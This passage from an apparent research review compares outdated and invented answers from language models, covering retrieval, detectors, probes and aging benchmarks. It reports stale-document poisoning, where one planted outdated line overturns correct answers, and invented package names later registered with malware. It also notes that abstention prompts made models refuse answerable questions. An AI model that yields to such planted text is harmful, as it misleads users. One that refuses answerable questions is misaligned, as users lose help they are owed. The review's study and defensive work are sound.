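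In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), simply telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when they lacked evidence eliminated hallucinated answers on a 50-item test, but both models then refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test was small and the models are old, so the needless refusals are probably a more general result than the drop to zero.

Abstention helps less with staleness, because a model's uncertainty may be low even when its answer is outdated. Elbadry and colleagues class an answer as stale-recall if it names someone who had left the post even before the model's cutoff, and 31% of these answers showed less uncertainty than the median correct answer. A confidence target would not stop these answers unless the model's confidence accounted for the time that has passed. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a coach's name as of its cutoff, and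 the chance of a change since then is 44%, as in the earlier example. The chance that the name is still right is about 0.95 × 0.56, or 53%. With a confidence target of 90%, the model would abstain if it made this adjustment but answer if it relied on its original 95%.

Models decline many questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of those about events after December 2024, but many questions in the test include a date, which makes it easier to recognise that the event may be too recent. Questions in ordinary use often lack that clue. *LLMLagBench* indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and mentioned neither an EU limit from February 2024 nor any doubt about its own information. The EU limit does not apply in the US, but a user in the EU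 would have had no warning that the answer might be outdated.

Some models, such as the OLMo 2 models that gave the year as 2023, are wrong about when the conversation takes place, and telling them today's date corrects that fault. Elbadry and colleagues, whose questions all name a year, provide the closest evidence on whether it also corrects outdated answers. For example, the question that Llama 2 answered with Tuchel asked about 2026.

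The year does influence the answer when a model has learned more than one name. The same researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in the year and had different correct answers, then copied the network's internal state at a single word and layer from one question to the other. In each of the six models, copying at the most effective point restored at least 86% of the first answer's advantage over the second. A date can therefore help a model choose between a former coach and the present one if the training text named both, but it cannot supply the name of someone appointed after the cutoff, and today's date is irrelevant to a question about a birthday. A reminder of the date might also turn one error into the other, if a model drops the old name as too old and guesses a new one.

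Some developers also supply missing facts in a model's instructions. In a blog post, Willison (2026) quotes standing instructions for Claude Opus 5 about Anthropic's temporary suspension of access to two other Claude models in June 2026. The instructions state that these events came after the training cutoff and direct the model not to deny them. This can prevent a false denial on one subject, but someone has to choose which facts to include and keep them up to date.

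### Does one process produce both errors?

One could object that outdated and invented answers have the same cause. In both cases the model computes which words are likely to come next, and no step checks whether the result is true. Elbadry and colleagues offer some support for this view, having found that the two kinds of answers build up through the layers of a network in nearly the same pattern. If the objection is right, the difference would lie in the training text and not in the model.

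The objection is right about the mechanism, so the premise that the errors differ in cause is better understood as a claim about what the training text provides. The text strongly supports naming the former chief executive, which used to be correct, but supports 365 answers about equally for an unrecorded birthday. The same computation therefore produces one very probable answer in the first case and many improbable ones in the second. This is why the remedies differ, with newer text able to correct the outdated name and a penalty for mistakes able to discourage guessing the birthday. A developer who penalises guessing but keeps the old text will still have a model that names the former chief executive.

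The theory of Kalai and colleagues fits this division. Their bound comes from facts that the training text rarely or never mentions, so it does not explain why a model repeats a name that appears thousands of times. They list the copying of errors from that text as a separate factor but do not analyze it formally.

The difference between one probable answer and many improbable ones is probably less clear in finished chatbots than in base models. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, than it had before. A finished chatbot may therefore give an invented date with as much confidence as an outdated name.

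Some facts also have only weak support in the text. Suppose two match reports from 2018 name the coach of a small club, and nothing later mentions the club. If a chatbot gives that coach's name today, the answer is outdated according to the record, but the model may have produced it much as it produces an invented one, by picking a slightly more probable name from many weak candidates. Newer text would correct this answer only if someone had written about the club since, whereas a penalty for guessing might well prevent it.

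## When search brings back a page that no longer applies

Retrieval can correct what a model learned in training, but outdated information can still end up in the answer in several ways. When someone asks a chatbot with web search who runs a company, the model decides whether to search and, if so, writes a query. A search engine searches its index, a stored collection of pages, and ranks those that seem relevant. The system fetches the top few, or uses copies it saved earlier, and adds their text to the question. The model then answers from that text, from its training, or from both.

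### Searches that never happen

A model that does not search answers from memory. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, tested how often this causes errors when nothing in a request hints at a change. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. One question asks directly whether Hoare is alive, and another asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book on programming languages, without mentioning him. They used an indirect request like this only if the model, with search switched off, recommended the person in all three attempts. If the model then stopped recommending the person with search switched on, it had probably found out about the change.

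With Anthropic's search tool and high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly but recommended the dead person in 31% of the indirect requests. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 100% and 8%. The median gap in accuracy between direct and indirect questions was 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15 points for people who had left an office. The gap may be smaller for officeholders because models treat them as likely to change.

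The researchers also logged every search in a common setup. Its instructions gave the date and the model's cutoff, and advised the model to search before answering time-sensitive questions. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort setting, at least three-quarters of the failures on requests about deaths came from runs in which the model didn't search or ran only unrelated searches. Higher effort settings helped mainly by getting the models to run the searches they had skipped. More effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on indirect requests about deaths from 35.5% to 94.5%.

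Checking everything would take a model a lot of work. Recommending a speaker, for example, involves unstated assumptions, such as that the speaker is alive. The model would have to identify and check its assumptions about each candidate, then do the same for every replacement.

### Old copies and old pages

Even a system that searches may read an old copy of the right page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages on their own websites, asked several companies' search tools about them, changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's tool began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. All three reuse stored copies and largely ignore websites' instructions on how long a copy may be reused. Even after OpenAI's system had downloaded the updated page, about 60% of its follow-up answers were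 still outdated.

The same researchers asked for publicly available numbers that only increase, such as the number of blocks in the Ethereum blockchain, so they could work out from each answer how old its source was. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. These tests used the companies' developer interfaces, and the consumer apps did not all behave the same way. A delay of hours rarely matters for the name of a chief executive, but it could matter for a product recall or a polling place that moves on election day. The answers did not show how old the copy of the page was.

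Old pages left online can cause a system to give outdated answers for years. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to check their own sites for outdated pages and PDFs that are still live. A search engine may rank such a page as highly as its replacement. Many retrieval systems convert the question and each document into lists of numbers, then compare the lists to estimate how similar the meanings are. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if an organisation amends a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are about equally similar to a question about the time limit.

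To measure the effect, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HOH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and wrote 96,124 questions whose answers had changed, such as which basketball team Russell Westbrook plays for. They built a search engine that held both old and new versions of the articles. With ordinary ranking, the top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. When the engine also gave weight to recent dates, the share with an outdated document fell to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70%.

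The old documents in this test are mostly earlier versions of the same article, so they resemble the current ones more closely than old web pages usually do. Near ties between old and new documents may therefore be less common on the open web.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how outdated passages returned by search affect a model's answers. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, one passage with the current answer and a second on a similar subject that did not answer the question. The model was right 93% of the time and gave a wrong or misleading answer 4% of the time. When an outdated passage replaced the second passage, correct answers fell to 83% and wrong or misleading ones rose to 10%. For the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, correct answers fell from 80% to 56% and wrong or misleading ones rose from 4% to 22%.

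The prompt in these tests included today's date, the date of each document, and an instruction to prefer the latest information. Accuracy also depended on the order of the two passages. Llama 70B did better with the newer passage first (90% correct, against 75% with the older one first), while Qwen 7B did much better with the older passage first (70%, against 42% with the newer one first). A developer therefore cannot rely on one order for every model.

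### How an outdated document overturns a correct answer

A model that can give the current answer on its own may switch to an outdated one after reading an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 "knowledge reversals", questions whose correct answer has changed according to dated official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One medical reversal concerns beta-blockers, which doctors used to prescribe routinely after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally.

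Let *E* be the set of questions that a model answers correctly without any document. For a question *i* in *E*, let *y*<sub>i</sub>\* be the current answer and ŷ<sub>i</sub> the model's answer after it has read an outdated document. The poisoning rate is

*P* = |{*i* ∈ *E* : ŷ<sub>i</sub> ≠ *y*<sub>i</sub>\*}| / |*E*|.

If a model gets 80 questions right unaided and then gets 20 of those wrong when given the outdated documents, *P* is 25%. Questions it got wrong unaided do not count, which keeps errors from memory out of the measure. An unclear answer counts as wrong.

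The researchers first asked 12 models medical questions without giving them any documents. Every model scored at least 88% on questions about changes settled years before its training, but scores on questions about recent changes ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5 7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The recent questions may have been harder in other ways.

Adding a single line with a year and the old recommendation overturned 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers to the medical questions and 37% of Qwen2.5 7B's, with no instruction to trust the document. Adding an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. Outside medicine, the line without that instruction overturned 15% to 17% of Llama's correct answers and 29% to 44% of Qwen's.

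The table gives poisoning rates for four models under the "follow" instruction.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The larger models were no safer overall. In these runs the outdated line was also falsely labelled "most current". Ahmed and colleagues tested the label separately on the two small models and found that it made no detectable difference when the prompt contained the "follow" instruction. Without the instruction, the label raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61% but had little effect on Llama.

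In medicine, even a model that answered correctly unaided usually went wrong when given an outdated document. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model released in April 2026, answered 92% to 100% of the questions correctly unaided, depending on the field. One outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy combined. The paper does not specify which instruction this test used, but its description of the method suggests the "follow" wording, so the medical rate would probably be different with a neutral prompt.

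Developers cannot solve this by training models to distrust documents, because retrieval is useful only if models defer to what they retrieve. When the researchers gave six Qwen and Llama models up-to-date medical documents in the same format, with the "follow" instruction, the models kept all of their correct answers and corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong ones.

The rates are probably higher than they would be in a working search tool, because the model saw one short line with no competing source. A real page may carry a notice that it is out of date, and a search usually returns several pages. The four open models in the table date from 2024, and the GPT-5.5 samples in software and platform policy were small. The experiment also did not test fabricated documents, so it cannot show that models rely on outdated text more than fabricated text. Earlier studies that Ahmed and colleagues cite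 found that fabricated text can also override a correct answer. But someone has to write a fabricated page, while outdated pages accumulate on official sites without anyone intending it.

### Why an end date works when a publication date does not

In the poisoning test, the current and outdated documents recommend different things, so a model might be responding to their content rather than their age. Ahmed and colleagues removed this difference for 50 reversals with a clear date of change. They kept the old document, the question and the two possible answers the same, and changed only the date when the model was supposed to be answering, using one date when the document still applied and one when it no longer did.

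They scored each model by the gap

*G* = *R*(valid) − *R*(outdated),

where *R* is the share of questions on which the model chose the old answer. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. Some prompts gave only the dates, while others also stated when the document stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
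|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the first column are partly reasonable. Some guidelines last for decades and others for two years, so one from 2015 may still apply in 2026. The model needs information beyond the publication date to determine whether a new guideline has replaced it. If the prompt gives the end of the validity period, the model only has to compare two dates, which the large models did almost perfectly.

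An experiment on the internals of the two large models supports this explanation. The researchers copied the network's internal state where the question's date appears from the "still valid" prompt into the "outdated" one, and nearly all of the preference for the old answer transferred. Copying the state where the document's date appears had almost no effect. Some of the network components involved also contributed when the models compared ordinary dates or decided whether a number exceeded a threshold, so the models seem to use a general ability to compare.

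The difficulty is that someone has to supply the end date. A page about Arizona's temporary deadline for fixing a signature can include its validity period from the start, but nobody could have put an end date on a page about *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* before the Supreme Court overruled that decision. For rules like that, a publisher or database has to mark the old document when the new one appears.

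Some retrieval systems try to retire outdated facts automatically. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a commercial product that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, and retires the old value when a newer entry contradicts it. In Yadav's own tests, ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer, and this rule reduced the rate to about zero. The rule suits facts that have one value at a time, such as who holds a post. Because it always keeps the newest entry, it could also let an invented entry replace a true one, so a database that relies on it needs some control over who adds entries.

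### What ranking by date can do

A cheaper remedy leaves the documents alone and moves recent ones up the list. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. It gives each document the score

*s* = (*m* + *r*)/2 + *b*/10.

Here *m* measures how close the document is in meaning to the question, *r* runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and *b* is 1 if the document explicitly mentions replacement and 0 otherwise. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones.

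With accurate dates, the re-ranker lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in law and medicine, for both Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o. In medicine, GPT-4o's rate fell from 62% to 53%. The rate stayed above 50% in all four comparisons. When the documents had no dates, three of the four rates fell by no more than four points, and one rose slightly. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document, so it did worse than a system that ignored dates.

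Dates on the web are often unreliable in this way. A site may stamp every page with today's date or change the "last updated" line after fixing a typo. Even an accurate date can mislead, because a new blog post may repeat a repealed rule while the law in force is thirty years old. Ouyang and colleagues also found that their search engine lost current documents when it favoured recent pages. Ranking by date is therefore most useful in a collection whose owner controls the dates, such as a company's own manuals.

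### Why an outdated answer passes a check against its source

Developers often check a retrieval system by comparing each claim in its answer with the documents it retrieved. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* (retrieval-augmented generation, or answering with retrieved documents) defines perfect grounding as every claim being supported by the supplied facts. If the system retrieves a company press release from 2023, an answer that invents a chief executive fails this check, but an answer that gives the one named in the release passes even if she has since left.

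Citation checks have the same gap. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) uses a rubric under which automatic graders award a point only if the linked page supports the claim. *L-MARS* (2025), a legal research system, labels a citation as unreachable if it is fabricated or its link is dead, but has no label for a case that a later court has overruled. An answer that describes *Casey* accurately but presents it as current law could therefore count as supported. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) acknowledges that its checker can miss errors that incorrect documents consistently support.

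Automatic correction can make a current answer outdated. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a feature that rewrites unsupported claims to match the source. In one example, the feature changes the date of the Battle of Hastings from 1065 to 1066. In another, the corrected text gives an interest rate of 4.5%. If a bank supplied last year's rate sheet as the source, and the model happened to give this year's rate, the feature would replace the correct figure with the outdated one.

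These checks do catch some staleness errors. If the search returns a current page but the model answers with an old name from memory, the page contradicts the answer. The checks also miss many invented claims. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested a widely used measure of this kind on 400 answers that experts had confirmed to be unfaithful to their sources, and the measure flagged only 36.8% of them. A better measure would flag more inventions, but it would still pass an outdated answer that accurately repeats an old page, because the comparison contains no information about the present. To catch that error, the check has to include a newer source or a record of when the old one stopped applying.

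### How much default search changes

The defender of a single fact-checking system can reply that chatbots now normally search before answering. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) cites a finding that leading models search for about nine in ten questions that depend on recent information. In its own test with 90 questions from buyers, training knowledge supplied only 14% of the content of GPT-5.6's answers. The defender can add that the experiments above exaggerate staleness because researchers chose the documents for the model.

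Default search has probably removed a large share of outdated answers, especially to questions that plainly need recent information, like "Who is the mayor of Paris?" But the nine-in-ten figure covers only questions that depend on recent information, and a model may not recognise that a request to suggest someone to write a foreword does too. Audits of answers to voters also show mixed results. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no verifiable factual errors early in the year, while de la Fuente and colleagues classed 6% of English answers as outdated in June with search enabled.

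## What automatic detectors catch and miss

A widely used chatbot gives too many answers to check by hand, so researchers have built programs that flag answers likely to be wrong. Some compare several answers to the same question, some use the numbers inside the network, and some look up whether a cited source exists. If outdated and invented answers need different detection, these programs should be good at catching one kind and bad at catching the other.

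### Comparing repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put each question to a model ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second language model then sorted the answers into groups. It placed two answers together only if each implied the other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The last step measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simplest version, if *n*<sub>c</sub> of *M* answers fall into group *c*, the semantic entropy is

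*H* = −Σ<sub>c</sub> (*n*<sub>c</sub>/*M*) ln(*n*<sub>c</sub>/*M*).

Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten times who runs a company.

| The ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All name the current chief executive | 0 |
| All name her predecessor | 0 |
| Seven name the predecessor, three the current one | 0.61 |
| Each gives a different invented name | ln 10, or about 2.30 |

A model that always gives the outdated name gets the same score as one that is always right.

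Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, it sometimes gave the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They call these answers confabulations. Elbadry and colleagues also apply the word to an unrecorded name that a model gives in all ten samples. Farquhar and colleagues' definition excludes such consistent errors, and they did not design their method to catch them.

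Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because of its training data, such as common misconceptions. They consider it unhelpful to call both these and arbitrary errors "hallucinations". An outdated name that appears thousands of times in the training text belongs with the excluded errors, even though the text was accurate when people wrote it.

Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, while three rival methods scored about 0.69 or 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The wrong answers in this test included consistent errors, so the score for arbitrary errors alone is probably higher.

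### Errors that a model repeats

Models repeat errors that were never true as well as outdated answers, so this blind spot is not strong evidence for separate checks. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each of their science and trivia questions and identified the wrong answers that meant the same thing every time. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on repeated ones, slightly worse than chance. Few wrong answers to science questions used to be right, so the method fails because the errors are consistent, whether or not they are outdated.

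In the same study, which included models with up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more.

Step-by-step reasoning may also make errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem agree. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "12" and two of them "15", the chance of agreement is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5), or 47%. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 30% to 49% for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and the tests used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, not dated facts. Still, a disagreement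 check that worked on older models may miss a larger share of the errors that reasoning models make.

Inventions can also escape detection in long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy for unsupported claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Entropy was about 30% lower for inventions that directly followed another invention than for the first in a run, and these later inventions were nearly four times as numerous. A chatbot that has made up a chief executive may then invent her university and start date with little variation between samples, because the text it is continuing already mentions her.

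One remedy is to use a second model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of those questions. Adding signals from a second model to a detector raised its score on repeated errors, for example from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. The gain would probably be smaller for outdated answers, because two models trained on text from the same years will often name the same former chief executive. Only a model with a later cutoff is likely to name her successor.

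Models share some inventions too. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 for computer code, then looked up the packages they mentioned (ready-made components that programmers install by name). All five had invented the same 104 package names. A check that compared only these models' answers could have passed those names.

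### Predicting which facts have changed

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a signal specific to staleness. They put 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts to six open models and recorded each model's internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, at the start of its answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

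*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the internal state, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe learned to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff.

The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest. They kept all the questions about a given fact in the same part, so the probe could not succeed by memorising which facts had changed. Most questions about drifted facts concern recent years, so a probe could also score well by using the year in the question. To remove this shortcut, the researchers also measured AUROC using only the years after each model's cutoff year. In this test, AUROC is the chance that a question about a drifted fact gets a higher score than one about an unchanged fact. It was between 0.94 and 0.98 with all years included, and between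 0.80 and 0.93 with only the years after the cutoff. Eleven methods based on confidence, correctness or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

A model's internal state cannot contain information about changes that happened after its training text ended. The probe must therefore be predicting change from what the text did contain, such as signs that a post often changes holders. It worked better for facts whose holders often appear near dates or words like "former" in a large public collection of web text (0.95 for the top quarter of facts, 0.78 for the bottom quarter). On the 92% of questions where the record showed an earlier change, the probe reached 0.91, while a simple score based only on how often the fact had changed before the cutoff reached 0.71. On the other 8%, the simple score cannot rank the facts, and the probe reached 0.78.

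The prediction also differs between models given the same question. When a new person took over a post between two models' cutoffs, the fact had drifted only for the model with the earlier cutoff. That model received the higher score with a probability of at least 0.975 in every pair tested. But each model had its own probe, trained on that model's labels, so part of the difference may come from the probes rather than the models' internal states.

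The probe predicts changes after the cutoff, so it gives low scores when a model names a former office-holder whose successor had taken over by then. Elbadry and colleagues see this as a strength, because it shows that the probe responds to more than an old name. But it is an important gap for oversight, because these anachronisms can still mislead a user who asks about the present. For five of the six models, they outnumbered the outdated answers about drifted facts.

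### How independent the drift signal is

Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the models encode drift separately from whether they are right or unsure. As part of their evidence, they trained similar probes for correctness and uncertainty. The cosine between the drift probe's weights and those of either other probe was at most 0.09, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction.

This is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The correctness and uncertainty weights were also nearly perpendicular to each other, with cosines of at most 0.15, although the two probes' scores had correlations as strong as −0.40.

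A stronger test removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the internal states and retrained the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Removing ten directions for either signal changed it by at most 0.006. The probe therefore doesn't need those directions to predict drift. Drift and error still often occur together in practice, since the models answered most questions about drifted facts wrongly.

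The near-chance scores of the other eleven methods show that low confidence is a poor guide to whether a fact has changed, but they do not show that confidence methods miss outdated answers. Their designers meant them to find wrong or uncertain answers, and the largest group in the full data is wrong answers about facts that have not changed. A detector that flagged all of these would be doing its job well but would lose points on the drift test.

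A simulation by the same researchers comes closer to what a deployer needs. It assumes that the deployer can look up at most 20% of the questions, and it ranks the questions by different scores to choose which to check.

| Score used to choose the questions | Stale facts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| First-token entropy | 45% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
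| Drift probe | 63% |

First-token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens of an answer. It found more than twice as many stale facts as random choice, so confidence signals are useful here, though weaker than the drift probe. An entropy threshold missed 37% of stale-recall answers (names that were already out of date at the cutoff) from Llama 3.1 8B, but 72% of those from Qwen2.5 7B.

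The effect on accuracy was smaller. After the lookups, 76.5% of the final answers were correct with the drift probe, 73.0% with first-token entropy and 71.7% with random choice. The simulation assumed that every lookup returned the right answer.

Semantic entropy did little better than chance at detecting outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues attribute this to stale-recall answers being perfectly self-consistent, which is probably too strong. If models gave the same outdated name every time, semantic entropy would be zero for all these answers, and the method would find fewer of them than random choice does. It found slightly more, so some outdated answers must vary from one sample to the next.

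The strongest evidence for separate checks comes from another version of the test, which included only answers that named someone who had really held the post. This restriction removes most invented answers. With the same 20% budget, the drift probe found an average of 66% of the outdated answers, and the best of nine other methods found 34%. Confidence methods therefore seem to lose much of their value when the errors are outdated names.

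The result for past rate of change supports both sides of the dispute. A score based on how often a fact has changed is useless for detecting an invented birthday, because a birthday never changes, and this supports separate detection. But the score also achieves about two-thirds of the drift probe's gain over random choice and needs only a public record, so a deployer could use it with any chatbot, including one whose internal states are secret.

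### Telling outdated answers from invented ones

The drift probe flags facts rather than answers, so it doesn't show whether a wrong answer about a drifted fact is outdated or invented. To distinguish the two, Elbadry and colleagues trained a provenance probe on stale-recall answers and answers that matched nobody in the record. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99, so the internal states differ even when the two kinds of answer look alike to a user.

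The contributions of the network's layers to outdated and invented answers were closely correlated (0.82 to nearly 1). This similarity weakens the premise that the two errors have different causes, and it helps explain why methods that use only the output have trouble telling them apart.

The provenance result is based on small numbers. Qwen2.5 7B gave only 18 stale-recall answers, so a test on a fifth of the facts would include about four of them, and the margin of error for that model is ±0.11. The comparison also leaves out the most ordinary staleness error, in which a model names the person who held the post at its cutoff. Models may also be more likely to remember a real former coach if the club is well known, so the probe could partly be detecting how familiar the club is.

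The probe's practical use is also limited. The researchers trained it only on wrong answers about drifted facts, so a deployer would have to know that an answer was wrong before using the probe to sort it. A deployer who learned of the error from a dated record could use the same record to sort it.

All six models have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs no later than June 2024, and Elbadry and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Probes can at least detect inventions in larger models. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

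The detectors' training labels do not separate outdated from invented details. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web and labelled each name or date by whether it found supporting evidence. It could label a former chief executive's name as supported if the search returned an old press release, and as unsupported if the search returned a new one. The result shows that internal signals remain useful at 70 billion parameters, but not whether a separate drift signal exists at that size.

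Outsiders cannot see the internal states of closed models such as Claude. Obeso and colleagues offer a partial workaround, since a probe trained on one model could also flag fabricated details in another model's text. This may not work for drift, because whether a fact has changed since training depends on the training cutoff of the model that gave the answer.

### Looking up whether a source exists

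Software can check whether a reference exists without using the model. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a tool that looks up academic references in the scholarly databases CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested it and four similar tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and references that nobody could verify.

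| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The two most sensitive tools missed almost no fabricated references, but they also flagged about half of the genuine ones. The causes include errors in extracting references from PDFs and gaps in the databases. At that rate, a paper with 40 genuine references would receive about 20 false alarms. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) therefore recommends checking each flagged reference by hand rather than rejecting it automatically.

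False alarms matter especially because most published papers contain no fabricated references. Badalova and Mayr summarise an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers that found fabricated references in roughly one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Even at the 2026 rate, a tool that flagged half of all genuine references would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

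Links are easier to check than references, but the check helps only if the model acts on the result. Rao and colleagues gave their link checker to a small model, GPT-5 nano, which kept proposing links the checker had already flagged. 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

None of these lookups shows whether a genuine source still applies. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for citation checkers that covers whether a cited work exists and whether its bibliographic details are consistent. A withdrawn medical guideline or an overruled case such as *Casey* can pass both checks.

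A check for whether a software package exists can itself become outdated. Churilov first compared the package names that models gave with lists from 2025, so newer packages looked like inventions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 51 of 1,394 supposed inventions were packages that already existed when the model named them. Another 189 were correct names for components within real packages, so the old lists were not the main source of false alarms.

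The corrected version checks two live registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. It counts a name as missing only if two separate lookup methods fail to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also compares each package's date with the date of the model's answer. By this standard, 3.6% to 5.0% of the five models' package mentions were invented.

An invented package name can also become real after the model gives it. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. A programmer who looked up the malicious package while it was online would have found it, and installing it would have run an attacker's code.

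Existence checks catch some outdated answers that refer to things that no longer exist. At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. Ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone and a lookup fails. The other 13 were on npm, which had replaced them with placeholders, so a check that looks only for an entry under the name could pass them. Such a check would also pass a package that its developers had abandoned for a newer one, if the old entry was still in the registry.

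## How evaluators and red-teamers test for each kind

Evaluators measure how often a chatbot is wrong by comparing its answers with an answer key, but the key can also go out of date. In 2025, the key for SelfAware, a 2023 set of test questions, still listed China as the world's most populous country, so a chatbot that correctly answered "India" would have been marked wrong.

### Answer keys that go out of date

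Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for such answers in five widely used benchmarks. A language model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, those whose factual answers can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025, a program searched the web for the current answer to each, and GPT-4o-mini extracted it from the pages. Human reviewers checked 105 of these extracted answers and judged about 90% accurate.

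For each time-sensitive question, let *y* be the key's answer, *y*\* the current answer from the web and ŷ the answer of the model under test. The researchers define three measures:

- The **dataset drift score** is the share of questions where *y* ≠ *y*\*, so the key is outdated.
- The **evaluation misleading rate** is the share where ŷ = *y*\* but ŷ ≠ *y*, so the model is up to date and loses the point anyway.
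- The **temporal alignment gap** is the share where ŷ = *y*\* minus the share where ŷ = *y*. It is positive if the model agrees with the world more often than with the key.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 time-sensitive questions and the answer key is outdated on 30 of them. A model gives the current answer to 12 of the 30, the old answer to 10, and the right answer to 40 of the other 70. The drift score is 30% and the misleading rate is 12%. The model's answers match current facts 52 times and the key 50 times, so the gap is 2 percentage points.

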